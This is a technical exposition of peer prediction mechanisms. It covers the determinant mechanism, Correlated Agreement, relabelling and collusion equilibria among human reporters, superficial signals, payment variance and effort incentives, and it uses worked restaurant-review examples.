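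Let P be the channel that swaps the two answers, and let f(W) again be the agent's expected payment when the report pairs have distribution W. If the agent in the original example swaps and the peer is honest, the designer receives reports with distribution

P U = [[0.12, 0.06], [0.70, 0.12]].

An honest agent in another population could produce the same reports. That agent likes only 18% of restaurants and tends to like the ones that the peer likes less.

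Honesty can't earn strictly more than swapping in both populations. For the original diner, this would require f(U) > f(P U). In the other population, swapping turns P U back into U, so it would require f(P U) > f(U), which contradicts the first inequality.

If honest answers only have to earn at least as much as swapped ones, the two inequalities together give f(U) = f(P U). Kong states as a lemma that, for any number of answers, a rule that is truthful under every prior pays the same for honest answers as for any relabelling of them. The payments are also equal when the peer is dishonest, because U Sᵀ can replace U in the argument.

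The proof doesn't extend to other kinds of misreporting, because it needs a second strategy that undoes the misreporting. If a diner reports half of the bad meals as good, the designer again receives what an honest person elsewhere might send. But that person can't reverse the change, because they can't tell which of their "yes" signals to turn into "no". Zheng and colleagues make this point too, but overstate it by writing that only relabellings have an inverse. The matrix for hiding half of the bad meals has the inverse [[1, −1], [0, 2]], but this isn't a strategy, because a probability can't be negative.

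This is why Kong's strictness clause makes an exception for relabellings. Without that exception, no prior-independent mechanism could be dominantly truthful. Kong and Schoenebeck give the same reason for the exception in their definition. Kong's 2021 definition needs no explicit exception because it requires honesty to beat only uninformative strategies, and a relabelled report is still informative because it depends on the signal.

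### When everyone relabels

If people also report forecasts, a mechanism can penalise a person who relabels alone, but a group can still relabel together. Suppose all the diners in the original city swap their answers and adjust their forecasts. A diner who had a bad meal reports "yes" and forecasts that 33.3% of the others will also report "yes". In a city where 82% of meals are bad, an honest diner might send the same message after a good meal. The designer therefore pays both groups the same, and each diner has the same incentives as their counterpart in the other city.

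*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, also by Kong and Schoenebeck, uses this observation to derive two results about mechanisms that don't use the prior. If honesty is a strict equilibrium for every prior in a broad class, so is every collective relabelling. Each relabelling also pays the group at least as much as honesty under at least one prior.

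Rotating three answers illustrates the proof of the second result. Everyone reports "good" for poor meals, "excellent" for good ones and "poor" for excellent ones. Let w(Q) be the total expected payment to an honest group with prior Q, and let Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ be the priors that result from rotating the names in Q once, twice and three times. A group with prior Q that rotates its answers earns w(Q₁). If honesty always earned more than rotation, then

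w(Q) > w(Q₁) > w(Q₂) > w(Q₃).

But three rotations restore the original names, so Q₃ is Q, and w(Q) would have to be larger than itself.

At best, a designer can make honesty pay as much as the relabellings and more than everything else. The same paper comes close with its *Disagreement Mechanism*, in which participants answer one question and give a forecast. Honesty earns the same as any collective relabelling and more than every other equilibrium in which all participants use the same strategy. Each person gains by agreeing with others, but the group's total pay rises when people with different signals disagree more. People who collude use their knowledge of each other's strategies to agree more, which lowers the total.

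Kong and Schoenebeck later extended the impossibility to groups in which each person uses a different relabelling. Their proof covers only relabellings that everyone shares if the designer knows that the prior is symmetric, meaning it stays the same when the participants trade places. But knowing that the prior is symmetric isn't always enough to detect one person who swaps their answers. In the second city, where half the meals are good, one person's swap turns the prior into [[1/6, 1/3], [1/3, 1/6]], which is still symmetric.

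### Naming the rows of a table

How much must a designer know to rule out relabelling? Suppose the designer has learned the exact joint distribution of the reports, but someone has erased the names of the agent's answers:

| | Peer reports "yes" | Peer reports "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's answer A | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Agent's answer B | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Zheng and colleagues prove that honesty can be strictly best only if the designer can tell which answer each row represents. This is impossible if the designer considers every prior possible. If the designer knows that the signals are positively correlated, they can use the sign of the determinant, because calling B "yes" would make it negative. If they know that the agent likes most restaurants, the "yes" row is the one with the larger total.

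The condition applies to any payment rule and any number of questions, as long as people use consistent strategies. As above, the proof compares two priors, U and P U, that the designer considers possible.

Even when the row totals identify which row is "yes", random reports with the same totals earn as much as honest ones if the agent's and the peer's signals are unrelated.

### Scoring each question separately

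For a narrower class of rules, Zheng and colleagues found a necessary and sufficient condition. These rules pay a separate amount for each of the agent's reports, though that amount may depend on everything the peer reported.

One way to reward agreement beyond chance uses two questions. For each report, the agent earns a dollar if it matches the peer's report on the same question and loses a dollar if it matches the peer's report on the other one. Let v be the share of restaurants that an honest peer likes, and let b be the agent's probability that the peer liked this one. Reporting "yes" earns b − v on average, and reporting "no" earns (1 − b) − (1 − v) = v − b. So "yes" is better exactly when b > v.

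A payment table for one question has a fixed dividing line, so it can't suit both cities. Here the line moves with the peer's overall rate of "yes":

| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing line | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Belief after a good meal | 0.854 | 0.667 |
| Belief after a bad meal | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Zheng and colleagues use agreement beyond chance as their example of how several questions can elicit what one question can't. The designer needs to know only that the prior is categorical, which means positively correlated when there are two possible answers.

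The general condition has two parts. First, for each possible distribution of the peer's reports, some power diagram must put the beliefs that follow different signals into different regions. Second, the diagram can change with that distribution only in a limited way. If there are T questions, its sites and weights must be weighted sums of the probabilities of the peer's possible lists of reports on the other T − 1 questions. The designer never sees the distribution, so the rule can only attach payments to lists of reports, and the agent's expectation averages over those lists. For a categorical prior with three answers, agreement beyond chance creates three regions that meet at the peer's overall distribution, wherever that is.

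The condition fails if tastes may also be opposed. When the peer likes 82% of restaurants, the belief 0.667 follows a bad meal under U and a good meal under P U. No rule that scores questions separately can make honesty strictly better in both cases. If such a rule must be at least weakly truthful under every prior, the agent's report can't affect the expected payment, by the same reasoning as for a single question. The determinant mechanism avoids this by evaluating several of the agent's reports together, but honesty then earns only as much as relabelling.

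### Knowledge that breaks the tie

A designer who knows that tastes are positively correlated can make honesty strictly better than swapping labels. Paying for agreement beyond chance does this with two questions, whereas Aznag and colleagues showed that even with three, no useful payment works for every prior. It also pays honest agents about 18 times as much as the determinant mechanism does with four questions.

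Paying for agreement beyond chance penalises honesty when people disagree systematically. Suppose one diner likes lively restaurants and the peer likes quiet ones, so that their joint distribution is P U. This diner gains f(U) − f(P U) by swapping answers, which is the same amount the original diner loses by swapping. A different payment rule wouldn't remove this problem, because any penalty for relabelling in one population is an equal reward for it in the other.

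With more than two answers, the signs of the correlations may be enough to make honesty strictly best. Zheng and colleagues restate the condition for this under Shnayder and colleagues' Correlated Agreement, which is that no two answers have the same pattern of signs. "Good" and "excellent" in the earlier example fail this condition.

Knowing which answer is more common also works, and it doesn't exclude people with opposed tastes. Suppose the designer knows that the agent likes more than half of all restaurants. The designer can run the determinant mechanism on four questions and double the result if the agent reports "yes" on a fifth. The expected payment becomes

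4 (det W)² × (1 + r),

where r is the probability that the agent reports "yes". With an honest peer, the original diner earns 0.0055 by being honest and 0.0036 by swapping. Exaggerating the number of good meals raises r, but the determinant shrinks and the agent always loses more than they gain. This rule suits agents whether they tend to agree or disagree with their peer. It fails for a fussy agent who likes fewer than half of the restaurants and would earn more by swapping.

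Even complete knowledge of the prior doesn't always help. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that, with two answers and a symmetric prior, a designer can choose the scoring rule and slightly modify the mechanism so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium. This works against a collective swap only if the swap changes the distribution of reports. In the second city, good and bad meals are equally common, so if both people swap their answers, the pairs of reports have exactly the same distribution as honest ones, and any payment rule based on them gives the same expected payments in both cases.

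### How much harm relabelling does

Han and colleagues prove that reports are as useful as possible for every decision exactly when all participants observe their signals and either report them honestly or relabel them. But anyone using relabelled reports has to know how each participant changed the labels.

A reader who takes the answers at face value can draw the wrong conclusion. In the earlier example, 88% of diners like a good restaurant and 36% like a bad one. If some of them swap their answers, a review site receives these shares of "yes":

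| Share of diners who swap | Good restaurant | Bad restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 36% |
| One in five | 73% | 42% |
| Half | 50% | 50% |
| All | 12% | 64% |

When half of the diners swap, the averages are useless, although each diner's reports are as informative as before. With enough reports, the site could sort the diners into two groups that tend to disagree with each other. To tell which group was honest, it would still need outside knowledge, such as an assumption that most people are honest.

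Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling a minor threat because it is unnatural and risky, and takes as much effort as honesty. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* adds that it requires extreme coordination. The points about risk and coordination hold for mechanisms in which a lone relabeller loses money, but not for the determinant mechanism, where a diner can swap labels alone without changing anyone's expected payment.

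A better argument for the determinant mechanism is that honesty is a *focal point*, an option that people choose because it stands out. (Kong and Schoenebeck use "focal" in a different sense, for an honest equilibrium that pays the most.) The wording of a question makes the honest answer obvious, whereas someone who wanted to relabel ratings of one to five stars would have to choose among 119 other ways to arrange the labels. Relabelling pays no more than honesty, so even a slight preference for honesty is enough to make people choose it.

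But a slight preference for causing harm is enough to make relabelling more attractive than honesty. A competitor could open accounts on a review site, reverse every rating and collect the full payment while spoiling the rankings. A relabeller has to treat all restaurants alike, so a diner can't use this attack to praise a friend's bad restaurant without also condemning the good ones. Relabelling can also be accidental. Someone who thinks that one star is the best rating will reverse the whole scale, and the payments will never reveal the mistake.

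Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people abandon honesty for other equilibria. Shnayder and colleagues find Gao and colleagues' experimental evidence compelling, but also cite a study by Faltings and colleagues in which uninformative equilibria didn't seem to be a problem. Participants in that study had many possible answers, which made it harder to coordinate. Neither result shows how people behave when honesty and relabelling pay the same.

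Shnayder and colleagues also cite their own simulations of people who gradually move towards strategies that earn more. Honesty was much more stable when it paid more than the alternatives. Under the determinant mechanism, such learning would favour neither honesty nor swapping, because both earn the same on average however many people use each. Under agreement beyond chance with positively correlated tastes, the larger group earns more, so learning would spread whichever of the two strategies most people started with.

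## Strategies and signals that the guarantee does not cover

Kong's guarantee that honesty pays best "regardless of other people's strategies" covers only consistent strategies, which apply the same channel to each question separately. People who see a whole batch of questions can instead use a *joint-task strategy*, choosing all their reports together after seeing all their signals. With four yes-or-no questions, there are 16 possible lists of signals, and a joint-task strategy can assign any of 16 lists of reports to each. This gives 16¹⁶ strategies (about 18 quintillion) even without randomising, and only four of them are consistent: being honest, swapping the answers, always saying "yes" and always saying "no". Zheng and colleagues use an intermediate class, in which a person may apply a different channel to each question but can't let one question's signal affect another's report.

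### Choosing all the answers together

Frongillo proves that joint-task strategies don't help an agent under the determinant mechanism as long as the peers are consistent. For example, suppose there are four yes-or-no questions in two blocks of two. The probability that the peer reports "yes" on a question where the agent's signal is s is p(s), and the agent's signals in a given block are s and s′.

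- If the agent gives the same report twice, the block's determinant is zero.
- If the agent reports "yes" and then "no", the determinant is 1 when the peer does the same, −1 when the peer does the opposite, and zero otherwise. Its average is p(s)(1 − p(s′)) − (1 − p(s))p(s′), which simplifies to p(s) − p(s′).
- If the agent reports "no" and then "yes", the average is p(s′) − p(s).

When the two signals are the same, all of these averages are zero. When they differ, honest reports earn d = p(yes) − p(no) and reversed reports earn −d. For the diners with an honest peer, d is 0.187. Given the agent's signals, a consistent peer's reports in one block are independent of those in the other, so the average payment is the product of the two blocks' averages. This product is at most d², which the agent earns by reporting honestly in both blocks. This holds for every list of signals, so no joint-task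 strategy can earn more on average than honesty.

With more answers, the agent's reports in a block determine a sum of terms, each 1, −1 or zero, which multiplies a fixed determinant. Honest reporting makes every nonzero term 1, so the sum is as large as possible.

Honesty therefore remains an equilibrium for students who receive all their essays at once, but they often have no incentive to be honest. An honest diner has one good and one bad meal in each block only 8.7% of the time. In the other 91% of cases, a diner who has seen all four signals expects to earn zero whatever they report. If the designer keeps the blocks secret, this still happens 87% of the time, because the diner's reports then matter only after exactly two good meals and two bad ones. A student who thinks that all four essays should fail expects to lose nothing by passing one.

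When questions have more possible answers, more strategies tie with truth-telling. An agent who knows which questions are in each block can relabel the answers differently in each and still earn the full payment, as long as both relabellings take an even number of swaps or both take an odd number. For ratings of one to five stars, 7,200 pairs of relabellings meet this condition, compared with 120 when the agent has to use the same relabelling in both blocks.

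### A peer with a fixed list of answers

Honesty is not dominant against a peer who chooses reports for several tasks jointly. Frongillo considers two people who always have the same signal, with both answers equally likely. Suppose the peer ignores the restaurants and reports "yes, no, yes, no". An honest agent's determinant in each block is as likely to be −1 as 1, so honesty earns zero on average. An agent who submits the same reports as the peer earns a dollar every time.

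If both people send this list, each earns a dollar. If both report honestly, a block's determinant is 1 when its two signals differ and 0 when they are the same, so each earns a quarter of a dollar on average. Informed truthfulness fails too, because reports that contain no information pay four times as much as honest ones, and more than 300 times as much for the original diners.

The proof that honesty under every prior implies dominance doesn't cover a peer who always reports "yes, no, yes, no". The proof treats a misreporting peer as an honest one from another population. But an honest peer's reports are independent draws from one distribution, and no such distribution always produces that sequence.

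No other mechanism can do better when the peer always sends the same list. Suppose that list is y, and let M(x, y) be the agent's payment for sending list x. An honest agent earns the average of M(A, y) over the lists A that their signals might form. If honesty is dominant, this average must be at least M(x, y) for every list x, because the agent could always send x instead. An average can equal the largest value only if all the values are the same, so the agent's payment can't depend on their reports.

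This argument assumes only that every list of signals can occur. It still holds if there are more questions or the prior is known. Since both people ignore their signals, it already applies to the class of strategies that Zheng and colleagues use.

### What random question orders prevent

An agent has to know which question the peer answers first to copy a list. The determinant mechanism hides this by showing each person the questions in a separate random order. If two people both send "yes, no, yes, no", their answers are matched to the questions at random. When both determinants are nonzero, they are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so the average payment is zero.

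Random orders don't fully restore dominance. A peer might read the scale backwards for the first two questions, then notice the mistake and answer the last two correctly. With probability 1/3, the two swapped questions form one block. For an honest diner, that block's determinant then averages −0.0552 and the other's averages 0.0552, so the payment averages −0.00305. Otherwise, each block contains one swapped answer and one honest one, which cancel out, so the payment averages zero. The honest diner therefore loses about 0.001 dollars on average and would do better to report "yes" every time.

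Agreement beyond chance handles this peer better because, by the result of Shnayder and colleagues, only the average of the peer's channels matters. Honesty and swapping average to a coin toss, so the honest diner earns zero instead of losing money. The result covers channels that vary from question to question, but not reports that depend on the signals from other questions.

Even when the questions are shuffled, people can still coordinate using their content. Two diners could agree to say "yes" to every restaurant whose name begins with a letter from A to M and "no" to the rest. If half the restaurants qualify, each diner earns 0.25 under the determinant mechanism with four questions. The argument about fixed lists applies again, with the answers attached to names instead of positions, so no useful payment is dominantly truthful against people who can use the content in this way. Frongillo,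 Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, give the example of graders who base their reports on the first word of an essay, and think such behaviour can't be ruled out completely.

### Comparing one question with another

A person may also exploit an honest peer by using their own signals from several questions. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies*, point out that people taking multiple-choice tests avoid giving the same letter many times in a row, even when they believe it is correct. Such *task-dependent* strategies are the same as Frongillo's joint-task strategies. Zhang and Schoenebeck call a mechanism *omni-truthful* if honesty is a best reply to an honest peer among all task-dependent strategies.

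The determinant mechanism has this property, but Correlated Agreement can fail with three or more answers. Zhang and Schoenebeck study a version in which an agent and a peer answer the same two questions. The designer picks one question at random, rewards the agent if their report on it matches the peer's, and deducts a payment if that same report matches the peer's report on the other question.

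Under the earlier prior for poor, good and excellent restaurants, where "good" and "excellent" count as a match, suppose the agent finds restaurant A good and restaurant B excellent. An honest peer will rate A "poor" with probability 0.4 and B "poor" with probability 0.2. An agent who reports honestly expects to earn 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 if the designer picks A and 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 if the designer picks B, for an average of zero. If the agent instead exaggerates the difference between the restaurants by reporting A as "poor", the expected payment for A becomes 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which raises the average to 0.2.

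The designer can fix this by taking the deduction from a question that only the peer has answered. The agent then has no signal about the restaurant in that question and expects the peer to rate it "poor" with probability 0.5. Reporting A honestly earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and reporting it as "poor" earns −0.1. Zhang and Schoenebeck prove that this change makes any truthful bonus-and-deduction mechanism omni-truthful. The designer must assign each person a question that the other doesn't answer, but needs no new knowledge about the population.

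The guarantee doesn't stop two people from gaining by changing their strategies together. Zhang and Schoenebeck propose the *matching agreement* mechanism to prevent this. The designer takes the agent's report on a shared question and the peer's reports on that question and another one. The designer then uses the prior to compare how likely the agent's report would be if the peer had given each of these two answers to the shared question. The agent earns a dollar if the peer's actual answer to the shared question makes the agent's report more likely, and loses a dollar if the other answer does.

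Suppose the agent reports "good" and the peer reports "excellent" on the shared restaurant and "poor" on the other. After a good meal, "excellent" is 1.12 times as likely as usual and "poor" only 0.8 times as likely, so the agent earns a dollar. When answers are yes-or-no and positively correlated, the rule reduces to paying for agreement beyond chance.

Under matching agreement, no combination of task-dependent strategies pays more than mutual honesty. But honesty isn't dominant, because an honest diner still loses money if their peer swaps "yes" and "no". The designer also has to know the prior well enough to tell which pairing is more likely. Learning this from reports takes about as many questions as learning the signs for Correlated Agreement, and it makes the guarantee approximate.

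### Superficial signals

All of these guarantees assume that a person's signal contains everything they know about a question. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) instead models each person as having two signals, a careful opinion that takes effort and a superficial one that takes none. For example, a student can count an essay's spelling mistakes without following its argument, and a diner can judge the decor without tasting the food.

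Suppose half of the restaurants have attractive decor, everyone agrees which ones, and decor is unrelated to the food. If two diners report on the decor, each earns 0.25 under the determinant mechanism, about 80 times as much as for honest opinions of the food. A rule that rewards agreement beyond chance pays them 0.50 for reporting on the decor and 0.0552 for honest opinions of the food.

Gao and colleagues prove that every prior-independent mechanism for three or more people has this weakness in some setting. Suppose a mechanism pays everyone at least as much for honestly reporting signal X as for honestly reporting signal Y. In some other setting, Y is the opinion the designer wants and X is superficial. A designer who doesn't know the distributions uses the same rule there, so honestly reporting Y isn't the uniquely best-paid outcome. If Y also takes effort and X doesn't, everybody is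 better off reporting X.

The theorem is about which equilibrium pays the most, so truthful reporting may still be an equilibrium when diners can also report on the decor. If the peer reports on the food, a diner who reports on the unrelated decor earns nothing. But if the peer reports on the decor, an honest opinion of the food earns nothing and reporting on the decor as well earns 0.25, so truthful reporting is no longer a dominant strategy once strategies can depend on decor.

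If decor influences people's opinions of the food, truthful reporting may not even be an equilibrium. Suppose the peer likes the food at 92% of the restaurants with attractive decor and at 72% of the others. The joint distribution of decor and the peer's opinion then has determinant 0.05, compared with 0.0276 for the two diners' opinions of the food. If the peer is honest, a diner who reports whether the decor is attractive, instead of whether they liked the food, earns 0.010, more than three times the payment for honesty.

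One reply is to exclude the problem by assumption. Zhang and Schoenebeck state that their model has no such "cheap signals", because people can tell two questions apart only by the signals that the designer wants. Their theorems are correct under this assumption, but the designer has to find questions that satisfy it. Another reply is that Gao and colleagues' theorem shows only that a bad setting exists for each mechanism. People also have to settle on the same feature, and they may disagree about decor more than about food. But the diners' opinions are so weakly related that reporting even a vague shared impression could pay better than reporting those opinions.

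Gao and colleagues' remedy is to check some reports. With probability p, the designer obtains an opinion from a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and pays the person for agreeing with it beyond chance. Otherwise the designer pays a flat fee. Nobody's payment depends on a peer, so honesty can be a dominant strategy even when people have superficial signals.

Peer prediction increases the number of checks the designer needs. Suppose a critic agrees with diners as often as they agree with one another, and a careful opinion costs a diner one cent. An honest diner earns 5.52 cents on a checked report, and a diner who reports the decor earns nothing. If the designer pays a flat fee for unchecked reports, checking 18% of reports is enough to make honesty worth the cost. If the designer instead pays for agreement beyond chance on unchecked reports, diners who all report the decor earn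 50 cents on each of these, and honesty becomes the better-paid equilibrium only if the designer checks about 91% of reports. Paying ten times as much lowers the required share to about 2% with the flat fee, but only to 89% with peer prediction.

Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison and show that, under mild conditions, it applies to all the prior-independent mechanisms they knew of. They also report that a system with random checks and no peer prediction had worked well in a large class over three years. The designer of such a system doesn't need the full prior, but needs evaluators who are known to respond to the right signal and a rough idea of how much effort evaluation takes. For questions of taste, a critic is useful only if diners' opinions are related to the critic's.

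Another design, by Luca de Alfaro and co-authors, uses trusted reports only for students at the top of a hierarchy and compares everyone else with someone in the layer above. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, but students must know which layer they are in.

### Opinions that are finer than the answers

A diner's opinion is usually a matter of degree. Frongillo and colleagues model it as a number and assume that people report "yes" when the number is above a threshold. In their main example, the number is the sum of a quality term that is the same for everyone and a personal error, each with a standard normal distribution.

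Suppose a site asks diners to report "no" for the worst 18% of meals, and the peer follows this instruction. A diner whose meal is exactly at this cutoff has evidence that the restaurant is mediocre, and believes that the peer will report "no" with probability 0.30. That is higher than the overall rate of 0.18, so "no" is the better report under agreement beyond chance. The same is true for somewhat better meals, and the diner's best response is to report "no" for the worst 40% of meals.

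This is also profitable under the determinant mechanism, where it raises the average payment from 0.0072 to 0.0118. The data processing inequality doesn't prevent it, because the agent isn't distorting a yes-or-no signal. Knowing only whether a meal was in the worst 18% doesn't reveal whether it was in the worst 40%. Truth-telling is therefore not an equilibrium here, so it can't be a dominant strategy either.

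The determinant mechanism is vulnerable because two good meals no longer lead a diner to exactly the same belief about the peer. Suppose the peer will like one restaurant with probability 0.90 and the other with probability 0.80. Reporting "yes" for both still earns zero, but reporting "no" for the second gives that block an average determinant of 0.10. If the other block contains an honest "yes" and an honest "no", the diner gains by reporting "no" for a good meal.

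Let F(τ) be the share of opinions below a line τ, and let G(τ) be the probability that the peer's opinion is below τ when the agent's opinion is τ. Frongillo and colleagues show that people will keep to the line under agreement beyond chance only if G(τ) = F(τ). They find the same condition for the determinant mechanism, with some restrictions on strategies. In the normal example, only the median satisfies it. If people gradually adjust their lines to earn more, they end up reporting "no" for half the meals, whatever the site asked for. Output agreement is worse, because any line other than the median drifts until everybody gives the same answer.

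The problem is less severe when opinions form clear clusters. With three well-separated clusters, people can keep to a dividing line in either of the two gaps. However, the designer can't choose the distribution of opinions and may not know it.

Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for more detail than the designer needs. Diners might rate meals from one to four, with neighbouring ratings counting as matches under Correlated Agreement. In the normal example, the three lines between ratings settle where about 30%, 50% and 70% of opinions fall below them. The designer can turn the ratings into "yes" and "no" at any of these lines, but still cannot draw one at 18%. To predict where the lines will settle, the designer needs to know the distribution of opinions.

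Schoenebeck and Yu's learned scoring functions let people report the number itself, but the guarantee is only approximate. Chen and colleagues' ranking mechanism keeps its exact guarantee even when reviewers have detailed opinions of the papers, under the same assumptions about papers and reviewers as before.

### Questions that are not alike

A maps service may ask whether a restaurant is noisy, whether it serves wine and whether a wheelchair user can get in. These questions have different priors, and anyone can tell the questions apart.

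Under the determinant mechanism, people can then earn money from differences between questions. Suppose each block pairs a question to which 95% of people would answer "yes" with one to which 95% would answer "no". The probability that two people both have the rarer answer is 0.025 on each question. If both are honest, a block's determinant averages 0.855. If one instead reports the usual answer to each question without visiting the restaurant, while the other stays honest, the average rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Over two blocks, the lazy agent earns 0.81 on average and the honest one 0.73, so honesty isn't even an equilibrium.

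Correlated Agreement has a similar weakness. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer et al., 2016) gives an example with three yes-or-no questions in which the designer knows the correct signs for each. Honest people lose 0.078 on average, while someone who always answers "no" when paired with an honest peer gains about 0.147. The deduction is meant to cancel chance agreement, but it is calculated from questions on which chance agreement has a different probability.

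Mandal and colleagues correct the scoring table for each question. They take the probability of each pair of answers on that question and subtract the pair's average probability on the other questions used for deductions. A pair counts as a match if the difference is positive. The mechanism is informed-truthful if each table of differences is symmetric and has no zeros, and if people use the same strategy on every question. In simulations based on answers from a maps platform, it gave much better incentives than the other mechanisms tested.

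The correction requires the designer to know the distribution of answers for every question. The designer can estimate these distributions if many people answer each question, but the guarantee then becomes approximate. With m questions and n possible answers to each, every question needs on the order of n log(m/δ)/ε² people. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, that is 20,000 people for a yes-or-no question when ε is 0.01.

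A designer who knows which questions are alike can instead run the determinant mechanism separately on each kind. This restores the exact guarantee against consistent strategies without estimating the priors, but each pair of people must answer four yes-or-no questions of every kind.

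## How large and how reliable the payments are

With four yes-or-no questions, the determinant mechanism pays an honest diner 0.3 cents on average. Each diner wins a dollar, loses a dollar or gets nothing, and nearly 99% get nothing. The exact guarantee is about the average payment, which may be a poor guide to what any one diner receives.

### What one person receives

With the block probabilities found earlier, 0.0840 for a determinant of 1 and 0.0288 for −1, an honest diner

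- wins a dollar with probability 0.0840² + 0.0288² = 0.0079,
- loses a dollar with probability 2 × 0.0840 × 0.0288 = 0.0048,
- gets nothing with probability 0.9873.

An honest diner's payment has a mean of 0.00305 and a standard deviation of √(0.0127 − 0.00305²), or about 0.113, which is 37 times the mean. For every eight honest diners who win a dollar, about five lose one. A diner would need about 5,500 rounds, or 22,000 restaurants, to see the benefit of honesty in their own earnings, if that means an average two standard deviations above zero.

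Larger payments don't help, because they multiply the noise as well. If forming an opinion costs ten cents per restaurant, the designer must multiply the payments by 131 to cover the cost of four opinions. About one honest diner in 200 then loses $131. Giving everyone $131 in advance would prevent losses, but it is expensive for four restaurant reviews.

Payments become rarer as the number of possible answers grows. Suppose two people rate ten restaurants from one to five stars, always agree, and use each rating equally often. The tables for the two blocks of five questions then have nonzero entries only on the diagonal, and each determinant is the product of five counts. A determinant is nonzero only if each rating appears exactly once in the block, which happens with probability 5!/5⁵ = 0.0384. This must happen in both blocks for the pair to be paid, so the chance of any payment is 0.0384²,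 or about 0.15%. No other population earns more on average with ten questions. With twenty questions, each rating has to appear at least once in each block of ten, and the chance of a payment rises to 27%.

### Averaging over the order of the questions

Part of the noise comes from how the designer divides the questions into blocks. Suppose both diners like the same two of the four restaurants and dislike the other two. They earn a dollar each if each block contains one restaurant they like and one they dislike, but nothing if the two they like are in the same block.

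Aznag and colleagues remove this source of luck by paying the average over all possible orders of the questions. There are three ways to split four questions into two pairs, and two of them separate the good restaurants, so the diners in this example earn 2/3 of a dollar for certain. They would also earn 2/3 if they disagreed on every restaurant and each liked two of them. If the four restaurants produce all four possible pairs of reports, one split pays −1 and the other two pay 0, so the average is −1/3. Every other combination of reports pays nothing.

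The questions are independent draws from the same prior, so every order gives the same distribution of payments. Averaging over the orders therefore leaves the mean at 0.00305, while the standard deviation falls from 0.113 to 0.083. Averaging cannot increase any convex measure of spread, such as the average squared payment, because a convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function. Aznag and colleagues prove that for a given number of questions and a given expected payment, only one rule does not depend on the order of the questions. They also prove that this rule has the smallest spread by every such measure, so anyone who dislikes risk prefers it.

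However, it triples the chance that an honest diner loses money, from 0.5% to 1.5%. Each loss shrinks to a third of a dollar, so the average amount lost stays the same.

For k yes-or-no questions, let a be the number on which both people say "yes" and d the number on which both say "no". Let b and c be the numbers for the two kinds of disagreement. The order-averaged payment is

4 × [a(a − 1)d(d − 1) + b(b − 1)c(c − 1) − 2abcd] / [k(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)].

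It averages 4 (det W)² for every k, so additional questions reduce the noise without changing the mean. For honest diners:

| Questions | Standard deviation | Multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0828 | 27 |
| 100 | 0.0044 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 0.0030 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 0.0020 | 0.7 |

Aznag and colleagues show that the variance eventually falls in proportion to 1/k, so quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard deviation. In a few special cases it falls as 1/k², for example when two people always agree and like exactly half of the restaurants. Averaging over orders helps less as the list grows. For the diners, it cuts the variance by 46% with four questions but only 16% with a hundred.

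### Using saved questions to reduce the noise

The order-averaged rule can stop after three questions, for example when both diners say "yes" to all of them. Honest diners would answer about 3.2 questions on average.

Aznag and colleagues use the saved questions to reduce the noise. The designer runs the four-question rule with probability 3/4 and a five-question version with probability 1/4, stopping in either case once the payment is settled. The two rules take at most 3.75 and 4.75 questions on average, so the mixture averages at most four. Its variance is a weighted average of the two rules' variances, which is lower than the variance of the four-question rule alone. For the diners, the standard deviation falls from 0.083 to 0.077. Nobody yet knows how much further a better stopping rule could reduce it.

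Running the original mechanism only one time in a hundred, with payments a hundred times as large, raises the standard deviation from 0.113 to 1.13.

### Why effort depends on the peer's effort

Dominance doesn't ensure that forming an opinion is worth the effort, because that depends on the peer. Suppose the diner tastes the food at a share e of the restaurants and says "yes" at the rest, while the peer does the same with share g. The determinant mechanism then pays each of them

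0.00305 × e² × g²

on average, times whatever multiplier the designer chooses.

If the multiplier is 200, a diner who tastes at all four restaurants earns 61 cents on average when the peer does the same. This is worthwhile if the tasting costs the diner 40 cents. But the average payment falls below 40 cents if the peer tastes at fewer than 81% of the restaurants, because 0.61 × 0.81² is about 0.40. Tasting at only some of the restaurants is never the best choice, since half the effort earns a quarter of the payment. The two stable outcomes are therefore that both diners taste everywhere or that neither tastes at all. A larger multiplier lowers the 81% threshold, but never to zero.

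### Choosing which mistakes cost the most

The determinant also treats different kinds of careless work alike. Kong gives the example of Alice, who checks the quality of products. A quick check costs her 1 and finds every bad product, but it also rejects 40% of the good ones. A careful check costs her 10 and is right 80% of the time for both kinds. As channels, these have the determinants

1 × 0.6 − 0 × 0.4 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

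The determinant mechanism pays Alice the same for a quick check and a careful one, so she never chooses the careful check, though her employer would much prefer it. When a colleague, Bob, does quick checks at a cost of 1, the reports are worth 50 to the employer if Alice is careful and 15 if she isn't. After covering both workers' costs, the employer could keep at most 39 of the 50, or 13 of the 15.

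Volume mutual information can distinguish between the two. An agent's score is the total weight of the distributions that the agent could produce by distorting honest reports, and the designer chooses the non-negative weight w(W) of each distribution W. With two answers, a channel T reports "yes" with probability s after a "yes" signal and t after a "no" signal, and the score is

2 × |det U| × (the average of w(T U) over all s and t from 0 to 1).

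If w is a polynomial of degree d, multiplying the score by |det U| gives a polynomial of degree d + 4. The designer can pay this amount exactly using d + 4 yes-or-no questions.

Kong's eight-question rule uses 16 times the product of the four entries of W as the weight. This puts the most weight near distributions in which all four pairs of reports are equally common, and penalises one-sided errors, like those of the quick check, more than the determinant does. But if half of the products are bad and the peer is always right, the careful check still earns only 8.6% more than the quick one. For that gap to cover the extra 9 units of effort, the employer would have to pay Alice about 114 on average, more than twice what the reports are worth.

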